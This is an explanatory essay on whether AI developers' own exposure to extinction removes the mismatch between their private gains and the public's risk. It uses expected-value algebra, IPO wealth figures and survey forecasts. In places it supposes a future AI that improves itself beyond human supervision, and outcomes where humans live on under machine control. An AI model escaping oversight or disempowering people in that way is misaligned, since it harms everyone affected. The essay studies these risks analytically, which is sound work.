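# Whether AI developers' own exposure to extinction removes the risk-reward asymmetry

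## The argument that developers would die too

A common criticism of companies that build the most capable AI systems is that their owners and staff stand to make enormous profits if the technology works, while everyone alive bears the danger if it goes badly wrong. This mismatch between who gains if a risky project succeeds and who loses if it fails is called a risk-reward asymmetry. One reply, the shared-exposure argument, is that the asymmetry disappears for the worst danger. An AI that killed every human being would kill its makers too, so they already have every reason to be careful.

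"Developers" covers the leaders, staff and owners of AI companies. A chief executive can halt a project, a researcher can refuse to work on it, and a small shareholder may have no say. "Extinction" means the death of every human being, including developers.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He specialised in pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He had joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, "and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026)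 reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

The charge of gambling rested on Coxon's claim that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". In the longer extracts in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and voice their fear in private. He told CNN, in remarks that appear in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, that current models carry no risk of extinction. He fears a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

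Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), publicly agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, posted in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or similarly bad outcomes, perhaps within a few years. He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

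Hubinger's number is what people half-jokingly call a p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. Speakers define the disaster differently, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Hubinger spoke of all humans dying within ten years. Marks included outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction and gave no figure. Coxon also gave no figure, and his "end of the decade" is a much shorter period than Hubinger's ten years. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) presents Hubinger's estimate alongside a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave 5% to extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question concerned humanity losing control of advanced AI. The figures are of the same order, but the questions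 behind them were different.

Coxon's departure also cost him money. Anthropic staff must stay six months before any of their stock vests, and he left after four, as he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. The company was then preparing to go public, and it listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, counted the lost shares in his favour, because he had given up money for his views and nobody could accuse him of waiting for a windfall while telling others to forgo theirs. The sacrifice was incomplete, because he still held equity in OpenAI. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he called that stake "blood money" at Stanford University on 9 November, said that he liked money, was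 ridiculed online, and a few days later pledged its full value to AI safety organisations.

Giving up shares is evidence that Coxon means what he wrote, but weaker evidence that he has read his colleagues correctly. Forlini complained that Coxon offered no documents or specific incidents. The posts by Hubinger and Marks are stronger evidence on that point, since both still worked at the company and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its troubles just before a share sale.

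Many readers could not understand why anyone would build something they think may kill them. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* called this the obvious question. In a broadcast interview excerpted in Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, Coxon said that people reacted to Hubinger's post by assuming that someone working on the technology could not really think it so dangerous. He insisted that the belief was genuine.

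That disbelief reverses the shared-exposure argument. The reasoning is that developers would stop if they thought their work might well kill them, so since they have not stopped, they must not think so. Anyone who believes Hubinger and Marks has to find a flaw in that reasoning, and Coxon gave one explanation for each company.

He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes". On this account, they want to survive but have not grasped the danger. Staff at Anthropic understand the stakes well, but they carry on because of a race between companies, believing that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first.

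The description of OpenAI is one former employee's impression, and it does not fit everyone there. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Coxon had said "many", so both statements can be true. Pachocki's sentence also expresses the core of the shared-exposure argument, that somebody who has really taken in the danger will not want to rush. Coxon does not mention money in either explanation, but Marks names commercial incentives alongside the race.

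### The charge and the reply

Critics of the AI industry often borrow terms from economics, such as "externality", which means a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Suppose a chemical plant saves $1 million a year by discharging its waste into a river, and the waste does $5 million of damage to fisheries downstream. Owners who look only at their own accounts will discharge the waste, although this leaves the community as a whole $4 million poorer. They need not be wicked or ill-informed to do so, because they don't pay for the damage.

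A policy report discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for debate about how to do the most good, applied this reasoning to AI. It argued that AI companies expect enormous profits while society bears the harm, as it does with firms that pollute rivers or large banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. The companies will probably do something about the risks, but less than they should, and competition will push them to do even less.

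Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics and forecasting of AI, answered in a comment. He granted that AI has negative externalities, but thought every technology does and that AI differs in this respect only in the size of its effects, good and bad. He wrote that if AI poses an existential risk, "that risk is borne by both the developers and ...", so it was unclear to him whether developers have any incentive to race dangerously, provided that they are "fully rational and informed of all relevant facts".

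Barnett called the incentive unclear, which is a weaker claim than saying that none exists. He made the claim conditional on full rationality and full information, and he limited it to existential risk, without disputing the critics' point about ordinary externalities.

He attributed the danger to what he called a knowledge problem rather than to an externality. The long-term effects of widespread AI use are hard to predict, so developers may act unwisely out of ignorance, even with no motive to act irresponsibly. In the river example, the owners would now live downstream and drink the water, but nobody would yet know whether the waste was poisonous, so they could poison themselves without meaning to.

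Barnett wanted to keep the two diagnoses separate because they call for different policies. If AI does large harm to outsiders that its benefits to them do not outweigh, the remedy could be a tax on AI development or a regulation with a similar effect. A $5 million tax on the discharge would make the plant's owners treat the damage as their own, and they would stop. The same tax does little if the owners already count the full damage but cannot tell how large it is. That uncertainty calls for research into how AI is likely to develop and affect the world, as he suggested.

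A commenter on LessWrong, a forum long interested in AI risk, made a version of this reply to Ben Pace, who helps run the site. Pace held that people who grow rich by building machines they believe might kill everyone should at the very least debate a serious critic in public. The commenter doubted that money could explain their conduct. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, have families, and the commenter argued that in the scenarios under discussion they "would die the same deaths as the rest of us", whatever their wealth. The two companies had almost 2,000 employees between them at the time, and the commenter found it harder to believe that so many people were careless of their own and their families' lives than that a single small firm was.

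To make the point the commenter told a story about a king. Tired of seeing his people die of disease, the king decides to try a new method of vaccination on everyone. A council of eminent thinkers warns that putting viruses into people's bodies will kill them. Other eminent thinkers reply that the council is mistaken, and the king sides with them. Pace objected that nothing in the story would hold the king to account if he behaved badly. The commenter then changed one detail: the king takes exactly the same vaccine as his subjects. If he has got the chemistry wrong, he dies with them. AI companies are in the same position, the commenter argued, because "if CEOs build unsafe AI, they and everyone they valued in this life die". (Pace's answer was that high stakes tend to increase the pressure to explain a danger away.)

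The king has skin in the game, meaning that he bears a personal loss if his own decision goes wrong. The commenter thought this a stronger safeguard than the public debate Pace wanted, because a chief executive could attend a debate and then carry on as before, but nobody could escape an extinction. This differs from the stake Coxon gave up, unvested shares, which give their holder an interest in the company's success. The risk of dying gives the same person an interest in avoiding the company's worst failure, and an Anthropic employee with stock has both interests.

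### The argument in steps

Put formally, the reasoning in both comments runs as follows.

1. Extinction caused by AI would kill the developers along with everyone else.
2. People who would die from a failure have sufficient reason to prevent it.
3. So developers weigh the risk of extinction as the other people exposed to it would.
4. So, where extinction is concerned, there is no risk-reward asymmetry between developers and everyone else.

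Step 1 is true by the definition of extinction. The same definition means that the argument does not cover sub-extinction catastrophes, which kill, impoverish or subjugate very many people but leave survivors.

Step 2 concerns motive. "Sufficient" means strong enough to outweigh competing motives such as profit, fame or curiosity. The claim rests on the size of the loss. A fine or a fall in the share price can be worth risking for a large enough return, but most people consider their own death, and the deaths of their children, a far greater loss. Barnett's conditions apply to this step because a person can have an excellent reason to avoid a danger but fail to act on it through confusion or ignorance.

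The argument depends mostly on the move from step 2 to step 3, which faces an immediate objection. A developer who thinks only of his own survival counts one life, while extinction would take about eight billion, so he seems to ignore almost the entire loss, just as the chemical plant does. A defender of the argument can answer that the developer should be compared with each person individually. Each of those eight billion people, choosing only for themselves, would also weigh one life against the benefits of advanced AI. If the developer is in the same position as they are, his selfish choice is the one each of them would have made, and they lose nothing by his making it. This does not require him to care about others, just as the king may care nothing for his subjects and will still check the vaccine carefully because he is about to take it.

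### Three complaints under one word

People who object to an asymmetry between developers and the public may be making any of three complaints, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

The economist's complaint is that distorted incentives lead the person who decides to take more risk than he would if all the harm fell on him. This complaint appears in the policy report that Barnett answered, and he addresses it directly in his comment.

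Even a well-judged gamble can be unfair if most of the winnings go to a few people while everyone shares the danger. Pace made a similar complaint when he wrote that those involved "are getting rich risking all of our lives" and that he saw no justice in it.

Others object that developers decide for people who never gave them the authority. Exposing others to a danger they have not chosen is risk imposition, and one can object to it even when the decider is careful and the benefits are shared evenly. Coxon's thread largely makes this objection. He called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble" and held that nobody should start such a thing from the office chat of a private firm. Stanciuc also reads him as saying that companies should not make this decision alone.

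The king can be guilty of any one of these charges without the others. He might mix the vaccine carelessly because he does not intend to take it. He might mix it with great care and take it himself, but keep most of the wealth that a healthier kingdom produces. Or he might share that wealth equally but never have asked his subjects whether they wanted the injection. The commenter offered the shared vaccine as a form of accountability, which concerns the right to rule as well as the care taken, so the LessWrong version of the reply is meant to answer more of these charges than Barnett's.

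### What would have to be equal

Step 3 depends on developers standing where everyone else stands. A little algebra shows what that involves. Take one person who must choose between going ahead with a project and leaving things as they are. Let *p* be the probability that this person gives to extinction if the project goes ahead, *G* the value to this person of success, and *L* the value to this person of everything that extinction would take away, both measured against leaving things alone. Assume for simplicity that the project ends in either success or extinction. Someone who goes by expected value, meaning each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, will go ahead when

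(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*,

which is the same as

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the person's acceptance threshold, the highest probability of extinction at which they would still go ahead. Someone who minds extinction four times as much as they want success has a threshold of one in five. The shared-exposure argument amounts to the claim that developers and everyone else are on the same side of this inequality, which four equalities would guarantee.

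Gains would be equal if success brought developers the same benefits as everyone else. Cures for disease and cheaper goods might reach everyone, but shares, salaries, power and a place in history go mainly to the people who build the systems. All of these benefits are part of *G*.

The argument looks strongest in its claim that developers and strangers would lose equally from failure, because both would die. For each, *L* is the rest of their life and whatever else they hoped would outlast it.

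Beliefs have to match as well, because the *p* in the inequality is the decider's own estimate. Hubinger puts the probability of extinction within a decade above 10%. A colleague who puts it at a hundredth of that could go ahead in good conscience on terms that Hubinger would reject.

The last equality is in risk appetite, which is how much danger a person will accept for a given gain when the probabilities and outcomes are fixed. Two people can expect the same benefits, face the same death and agree on the odds, yet one can take the gamble and the other refuse it. In the algebra, they differ in the size of *G* relative to *L*, because both terms depend on how much the person values the outcomes as well as on the outcomes themselves.

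Step 3 could hold even if developers and the public differ on some of these four points, because the differences could cancel out. A developer with more to gain than the public might also be more frightened, and so stop exactly where an ordinary person would have stopped him. But the premises give no reason to expect this. Anyone relying on step 3 has to show either that developers and the public match on gains, losses, beliefs and appetite for risk, or that their differences balance.

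## Equal deaths but unequal gains

The acceptance threshold, *G*/(*G* + *L*), depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. A rich person with a great deal to lose and a poor person with much less will accept the same maximum probability of extinction if success would bring each of them the same fraction of what extinction would take. Equal deaths are therefore not enough to make two people accept the same risk, because their gains must also be equal in proportion to their losses.

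### If everyone had the same stakes

Suppose that success would bring each of the eight billion people alive the same gain *G*, and that extinction would bring each of them the same loss *L*. A planner who wanted the best for all of them together would compare eight billion times (1 − *p*)*G* with eight billion times *pL*. The eight billion cancels, which leaves the same inequality that a selfish developer uses, so the developer would make the same choice as the planner. This holds for a population of any size.

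This is the shared-exposure argument at its strongest. The selfish developer still counts only one death in eight billion, but in this imagined case he also receives only one share in eight billion of the benefits. The chemical plant's owners, by contrast, keep the whole $1 million saving and bear none of the $5 million damage. They would still discharge the waste if they had to pay 1% of the damage, or $50,000, but they would stop if they also kept only 1% of the saving, or $10,000, even though both sums are small compared with the totals.

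More generally, let a developer receive a share *s* of everyone's gains and bear a share *t* of everyone's losses. With *G* and *L* now standing for the totals, his threshold is *sG*/(*sG* + *tL*). When *s* equals *t*, he chooses as the planner would. He accepts more risk than the planner if *s* is larger than *t*, and less if it is smaller. In an extinction, *t* is about one in eight billion if each person's loss counts the same. To prove that a developer takes too much risk, a critic has to show that the developer's share of the gains is larger than his share of the losses, not just that his share of the losses is small.

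### Two people who agree on the odds

If *L* is 1, *G* measures the gain from success as a fraction of what a person would lose through extinction. If a typical member of the public has a *G* of 0.05, advanced AI would improve her life by a twentieth of what she would lose by dying, and she would stop at an extinction probability of 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%. If a developer has a *G* of 0.5 because he would also gain wealth and influence, he would stop at 0.5/1.5, or 33%. Both values of *G* are illustrative. The table gives each person's expected gain or loss at several probabilities of extinction.

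| Probability of extinction | Typical person (*G* = 0.05) | Developer (*G* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.04 | +0.49 |
| 4.8% | 0 | +0.43 |
| 10% | −0.06 | +0.35 |
| 20% | −0.16 | +0.20 |
| 33% | −0.30 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.37 | −0.10 |

At a 10% risk of extinction, she would refuse and he would go ahead. They agree about the danger, they would die in the same catastrophe, and neither has made a mistake. The developer's fear of death does restrain him, since he too refuses at 40%, but how much risk he accepts depends on what he stands to gain.

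Some well-known estimates of the danger fall between these two thresholds. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Hubinger's figure of over 10%, Elon Musk's, which has been as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction. The same inequality also gives the gain needed to justify a given risk. At 10%, success has to be worth at least a ninth of what extinction would take; at 20%, a quarter; and at 25%, a third. For most people, cheaper goods and better software would hardly be worth a quarter of their remaining life, though a technology that greatly lengthened life might be.

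Axios also compares these odds with a one-in-ten chance that a new generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe, which almost no passenger would tolerate. The comparison shows how large a 10% risk is, but a traveller gains little from any one flight. If a trip is worth a hundred-thousandth of the rest of her life, it justifies at most about a one-in-100,000 risk of death. The promised benefits of AI are much larger, so a person could consistently refuse the flight and accept a higher risk from AI. The size of the risk she could accept depends on how much AI would benefit her.

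### A researcher with a career to lose

Katja Grace, founder of AI Impacts, described a more concrete case in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). A researcher can deploy the largest model yet built or try to call off the project. The researcher believes that models will threaten humanity once they reach some unknown size, and that there is a 1% chance this model is that large. Calling off the project would badly damage the researcher's career. The researcher cares a lot about the future of humanity, but not ten times as much as about that career.

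Suppose the researcher's whole career is worth 1 and the future of humanity is worth 10, the upper limit of Grace's description. At the 1% risk the researcher sees, deploying the model carries an expected loss of 0.1, so the researcher deploys if stopping would mean losing more than about a tenth of the career. If stopping would mean losing half of it, the researcher would accept a risk of up to 0.5/10.5, or 4.8%, which is nearly five times the risk they see. To refuse at 1% in that case, they would have to value the future of humanity about fifty times as highly as their whole career.

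Grace concludes that because most of the harm of extinction falls on others, a person who risks humanity "for private gain" will take more risk than is best for society. This conclusion depends on the gain being private. If the researcher's stopping deprived everyone else of as much as it deprived the researcher, relative to what each would lose in extinction, it would not matter that the deaths are spread over billions of people. In the case Grace describes, stopping deprives one person of a career and spares everyone a danger.

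A defender of the shared-exposure argument can question the assumption that the researcher values humanity's future at only ten careers. That future includes the researcher's own life and the lives of any children, and many people would value those alone at far more than ten careers. At a value of 100 careers, with half a career at stake, the threshold falls to 0.5% and the researcher stops. Grace supports the low weight by observing that people seldom give much of their wealth to poorer strangers who would benefit more from it. This is good evidence of how people treat strangers, but weak evidence of how they value their own survival. Her example shows that a sane person who cares about humanity could deploy the model, but not how many researchers have such priorities.

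Timing strengthens her case. If extinction would come long after the decision, the person who took the risk has time to enjoy the proceeds first. Let *f* be the fraction of the gain that someone enjoys even if extinction follows. The threshold rises to *G*/(*L* + (1 − *f*)*G*), so a developer with a *G* of 0.5 who can enjoy all of it beforehand will accept an extinction risk of up to 50% instead of 33%. (*L* also shrinks, because he has already lived some of the years he would otherwise lose.) Grace allowed for scenarios in which the danger takes decades to arrive. Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, which is still long enough to enjoy the proceeds. The public would enjoy some early benefits too, but developers receive salaries and shares within months, whereas a new drug can take years to reach a patient.

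In Grace's other example, a client can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI one for $100, and believes that hiring such AI systems is slowly taking power away from humanity. Choosing the AI lawyer saves the client $9,900 and adds only a tiny amount to that process. Members of the public can therefore face the same temptation as developers, on a smaller scale.

### What developers stand to gain

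Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on the shares already issued and about $1.5 trillion with staff options and similar rights included, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The listing raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and fell to $82.79 by 25 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026).

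Staff own a large part of this value. Employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, plus other stock awards worth more than 1.1 billion shares. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, put the total at over $270 billion at the first day's closing price. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gave $232 billion for a workforce of roughly 5,300. That averages about $44 million per employee, but the actual distribution is very uneven. Cameron cites estimates by the website Hill.com that nearly every employee became a millionaire, that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. These estimates are less certain than the totals because they come from a model of how the company granted its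 shares. An employee who resigns before shares vest, as Coxon did, gives up the gain on those shares.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold nearly identical stakes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated from the company's filing that each had about 240 million shares before the listing, or roughly 1.4% of the company. At the offer price, each co-founder was worth about $20 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). Each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million before tax. Bourgi (2026), in *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO*, calculates that this was only 1.4% of their holdings. The founders must wait up to a year before they can freely sell the rest, and most other holders must wait up to 180 days, although ordinary employees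 could sell up to a tenth of their shares from the first day.

Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in early November, up from $852 billion in March, and adds that the company has put off going public. Even so, current and former employees sold about $7 billion of stock back to the company in August, according to 界面新闻's *OpenAI据悉回购70亿美元员工股份，估值维持在8520亿美元* (2026). Musk became the first trillionaire, at least on paper, after SpaceX, which has merged with his AI company xAI, went public in June. SpaceX also builds rockets and runs a satellite network, so his fortune is a poor measure of what he would gain from AI.

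Outside investors also count as developers if the term includes owners. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. But millions of people own those two companies, many through pension funds, and most of them individually gain little from Anthropic. Founders and staff, who also make the decisions or carry them out, gain the most per person.

A founder's *G* is the gain from success relative to leaving things alone, so it is not simply the $20 billion. A company that stopped building more powerful systems could still sell the ones it has. Its shares would presumably fall a long way, since the price reflects hopes for future models, but nobody knows how far. But success on the scale the founders talk about could make the shares worth much more than they are now.

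All seven founders have also pledged 80% of their wealth to philanthropy, although IBTimes Australia's *Dario Amodei Net Worth* notes that the filing calls the pledges "voluntary and revocable" and says they are not legally binding. A founder with $20 billion who honored the pledge would keep $4 billion. Anthropic also placed 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, in a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price those shares were worth about $70 billion, or less than $9 for each person alive. The pledges and the fund move some of the gain to other people, but $4 billion is still far more than an ordinary person can expect to gain from AI.

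### Do extra billions matter to the rich?

A dollar adds less to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's. A founder who already has $280 million can buy nearly every comfort money provides, and it is hard to see what another $20 billion would add to his daily life. If it adds almost nothing, money barely raises his *G*, and the dollar figures overstate his incentives.

The strength of this objection depends on how quickly extra money stops improving a person's life. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of welfare. Going from $280 million to $20 billion takes about six doublings, so on that assumption it would improve a founder's life as much as going from $10,000 to about $700,000 would improve a poor person's. Few people would believe this about personal comfort. The objection is therefore persuasive for founders, who might barely notice what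 they gave up by stopping. It is much weaker for an engineer with modest savings and $10 million in shares that he cannot yet sell. The money could buy him a house, an early retirement and security for his children, and there may be thousands of employees like him.

If founders have a much larger *G* than the public, most of the difference must come from things other than comfort. Power is the easiest to document. The co-founders own about a tenth of Anthropic, but a single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely. Neither a donation pledge nor the falling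 value of an extra dollar reduces this power. A pledge may even add to it, because whoever gives away $16 billion decides which causes receive it.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, published by If Anyone Builds It as an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, considers a cynical account of this kind: people at AI companies get enormous pay and respectful attention from important people, and if AI does not kill everyone they might become "the god-kings of Earth". Yudkowsky and Soares think this explanation contains some truth but is overdone, and put more weight on self-deception and on habits that make extreme risk seem normal. Their doubt deserves respect because they know many of the people concerned, but they too are guessing at other people's motives.

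A developer who builds a safe superintelligence could be famous for centuries, but if his system kills everyone, nobody will be left to blame him. An engineer whose bridge collapses can expect disgrace, and fear of it makes him careful even if he never drives over the bridge. Extinction removes that penalty, so the developer is restrained only by the prospect of dying himself and losing whatever else he cares about.

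Satisfying curiosity is also a gain. Musk said he hoped AI would turn out well for humanity, but that if it did not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Everyone alive would see it, so this alone would not separate him from the public. But Musk had also said he would rather be a participant than a spectator, and only a few people can have the satisfaction of taking part.

The founders speak mostly of purpose. In his message on the day of the listing, Amodei recalled that his father died of a disease that later became curable (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*), and he said that AI could speed up medical progress. He also promised that the company would take as long as it needs to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business pressure. Now that his fortune is secure, he can keep that promise, though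 it was easy to make on the day his company raised $81 billion.

A developer's sense of purpose complicates the selfish calculation in his favour, because anyone who counts other people's cures as part of his own gain should, to be consistent, also count their deaths as part of his own loss. Suppose the developer with a *G* of 0.5 cares about each stranger one millionth as much as about himself. Together, eight billion strangers then matter 8,000 times as much to him as his own interests do. If each stranger has a *G* of 0.05 and an *L* of 1, his total gain becomes 0.5 + 400, or 400.5, and his total loss 8,001. His threshold drops from 33% to 4.8%, almost exactly that of the strangers, so even this slight concern for others is enough to remove the gap if he applies it consistently. Grace's researcher shows why this may not happen in practice. People do not multiply their concern by eight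 billion, and someone can sincerely care about humanity while giving it less weight than ten careers.

Pride, by contrast, adds to a developer's private gains. He may want diseases cured and also want to be the one who cures them, and nobody else shares that second wish. If he would feel a real loss on hearing that a rival had succeeded first, with the same benefit to patients, then part of what he wants is a private gain, like power or fame.

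### Most benefits of new technology go to others

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of new technology goes to the people who introduce it, counting only profits above a normal return on their investment and risk. He compared productivity growth with profit margins in the United States from 1948 to 2001, excluding farming, and found that innovators at first keep around 7% of the savings from their innovations. He assumed that this advantage shrinks by about 20% a year as others imitate them. Over an innovation's whole life, they keep about 2.2% of its value to society, though his estimates ranged from 1.3% to 3.3%. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he again concluded that producers capture only a tiny fraction of the value.

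If 98% of the benefits of AI go to other people, that seems at first to support the shared-exposure argument, because developers don't look like gamblers who keep the winnings.

Nordhaus's 2.2% figure may not carry over to AI. It is an average for a whole economy, and he observed that some industries, such as pharmaceuticals, keep much more. He expected internet companies to keep little because information is cheap to copy and newcomers could easily enter the market. Copying is still cheap, but few newcomers can match the roughly $900 billion that Anthropic has committed to future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. The figure also leaves out salaries and ordinary returns to investors, which are part of what developers gain.

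Even if the estimate is right for AI, it covers only how the benefits are split between innovators as a group and everyone else, while the acceptance threshold depends on what each person gets. Suppose that AI is worth $10,000 to each of eight billion people, or $80 trillion in total, and that this is the 97.8% that innovators do not keep. Their 2.2% is then $1.8 trillion. If 100,000 developers share it equally, each receives $18 million, which is 1,800 times as much as a member of the public, but has the same one life to lose. The two gains would be equal only if about 180 million people shared the innovators' portion.

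The falling value of an extra dollar narrows this gap but does not close it. Suppose the member of the public has savings of $50,000, so that $10,000 adds a fifth, while the developer starts with $500,000 and ends with over $18 million. If every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of welfare, the developer gains about twenty times as much welfare as the member of the public. That is far less than the 1,800-fold difference in dollars, but a developer with a *G* twenty times as large would still accept risks that the public would refuse.

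Nordhaus's finding does bear on whether the project is worth its risk for everyone together. When innovators keep little of the gain and others receive a lot, company profits understate what the public could gain from AI, and a critic who looks only at profits will set the public's threshold too low. In ordinary cases, the finding suggests that innovators are too timid, because they bear the losses from failure while others receive most of the gains from success. For example, a drug company might abandon a promising but expensive treatment. In the earlier notation, such a company has a small *s* and a large *t*. With extinction, by contrast, developers receive perhaps 2% of the gain but, as a tiny part of the world's population, bear far less than 2% of the loss.

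### What selfish thresholds leave out

Even if gains did match and all eight billion people had the same threshold, that threshold could still be too high, because each person would be weighing only their own interests. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later.

Later generations could lose a great deal from haste but gain little. If people take twenty more years to develop AI safely, someone born in 2100 will still have the benefits. Future people therefore add to *L* but almost nothing to *G*. If all future lives together count ten times as much as the lives of people now alive, *L* rises from 1 to 11 for each living person while *G* stays at 0.05, and the threshold falls from 4.8% to about 0.45%. Philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist have lost anything, and those who think they haven't would add much less than ten to *L*. Some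 people include the future in their own *L* because they care about their grandchildren or the survival of things they love. But as AI Impacts notes, many people claim not to care about humanity's survival for its own sake.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a risk writer who popularised the phrase "skin in the game", denies that a person's own death is the worst ruin. Resource Insights (2018), an online commentary, quotes a draft of his book Skin in the Game: "I have a finite shelf life; humanity should have an ..." Taleb also calls himself renewable, which he says humanity and the ecosystem are not. Other people can carry on after one person dies, which is impossible after extinction.

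Resource Insights concludes that societies should not do things that risk destroying humanity, such as fighting a nuclear war. That rule does not depend on *G*, so no gain could be large enough to justify the risk. Taken literally, the rule is too strict, because many activities carry some tiny chance of contributing to extinction. A workable version would have to ignore chances below some threshold. It is hard to imagine anyone who accepts the rule setting that threshold near 10%.

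If Taleb is right, the developer's own life is a poor measure of what he is risking, because he will die within decades whatever he decides about AI, while humanity has no fixed lifespan.

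## Catastrophes that developers would survive

A developer is certain to die in an AI disaster only if it kills everyone. Most AI catastrophes that forecasters expect would leave survivors, and the developers could easily be among them. Their fear of death therefore protects the public less from these disasters, and does not protect it at all from some of them.

### How often would a catastrophe be total?

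Published p(doom) figures often combine extinction with lesser disasters, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)* (2026) notes, and surveys often do the same. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A researcher who answered 5% may have been thinking mainly of a future in which people live on under machine control. This distinction is easily lost when others cite the result. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), apparently referring to the same survey, describes the 5% as the chance of an "extinction-level event".

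Forecasters in a 2022 tournament estimated the risks of catastrophe and extinction separately. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another with written reasons. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The median forecasts for AI by 2100 were as follows.

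| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |

Every extinction is also a catastrophe, so the gap between the columns is roughly the chance of a catastrophe with survivors: 1.75% for the superforecasters and 9% for the experts. The two groups disagreed widely about the size of the danger, but on either set of numbers at least three-quarters of it lies in disasters that somebody would survive. (Subtracting one median from another is only a rough guide, because the middle forecaster on one question need not be the middle forecaster on the other.)

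Those forecasts closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, surveyed a new panel in May and June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe on the same scale by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute gives no matching figure for extinction, so the 2022 tournament is still the better guide to how much of the catastrophic risk is a risk of extinction.

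Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), on a public forecasting site, asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. The community estimate from 241 forecasters was 45%, within a range of 13% to 86%. It had been 68% at an earlier count of 226 answers, and an estimate that shifts this much deserves little trust. Even a 95% loss would leave about 400 million people alive.

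Smaller disasters are much more likely. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the general public 35%. Experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which implies about a 15% chance of one by then.

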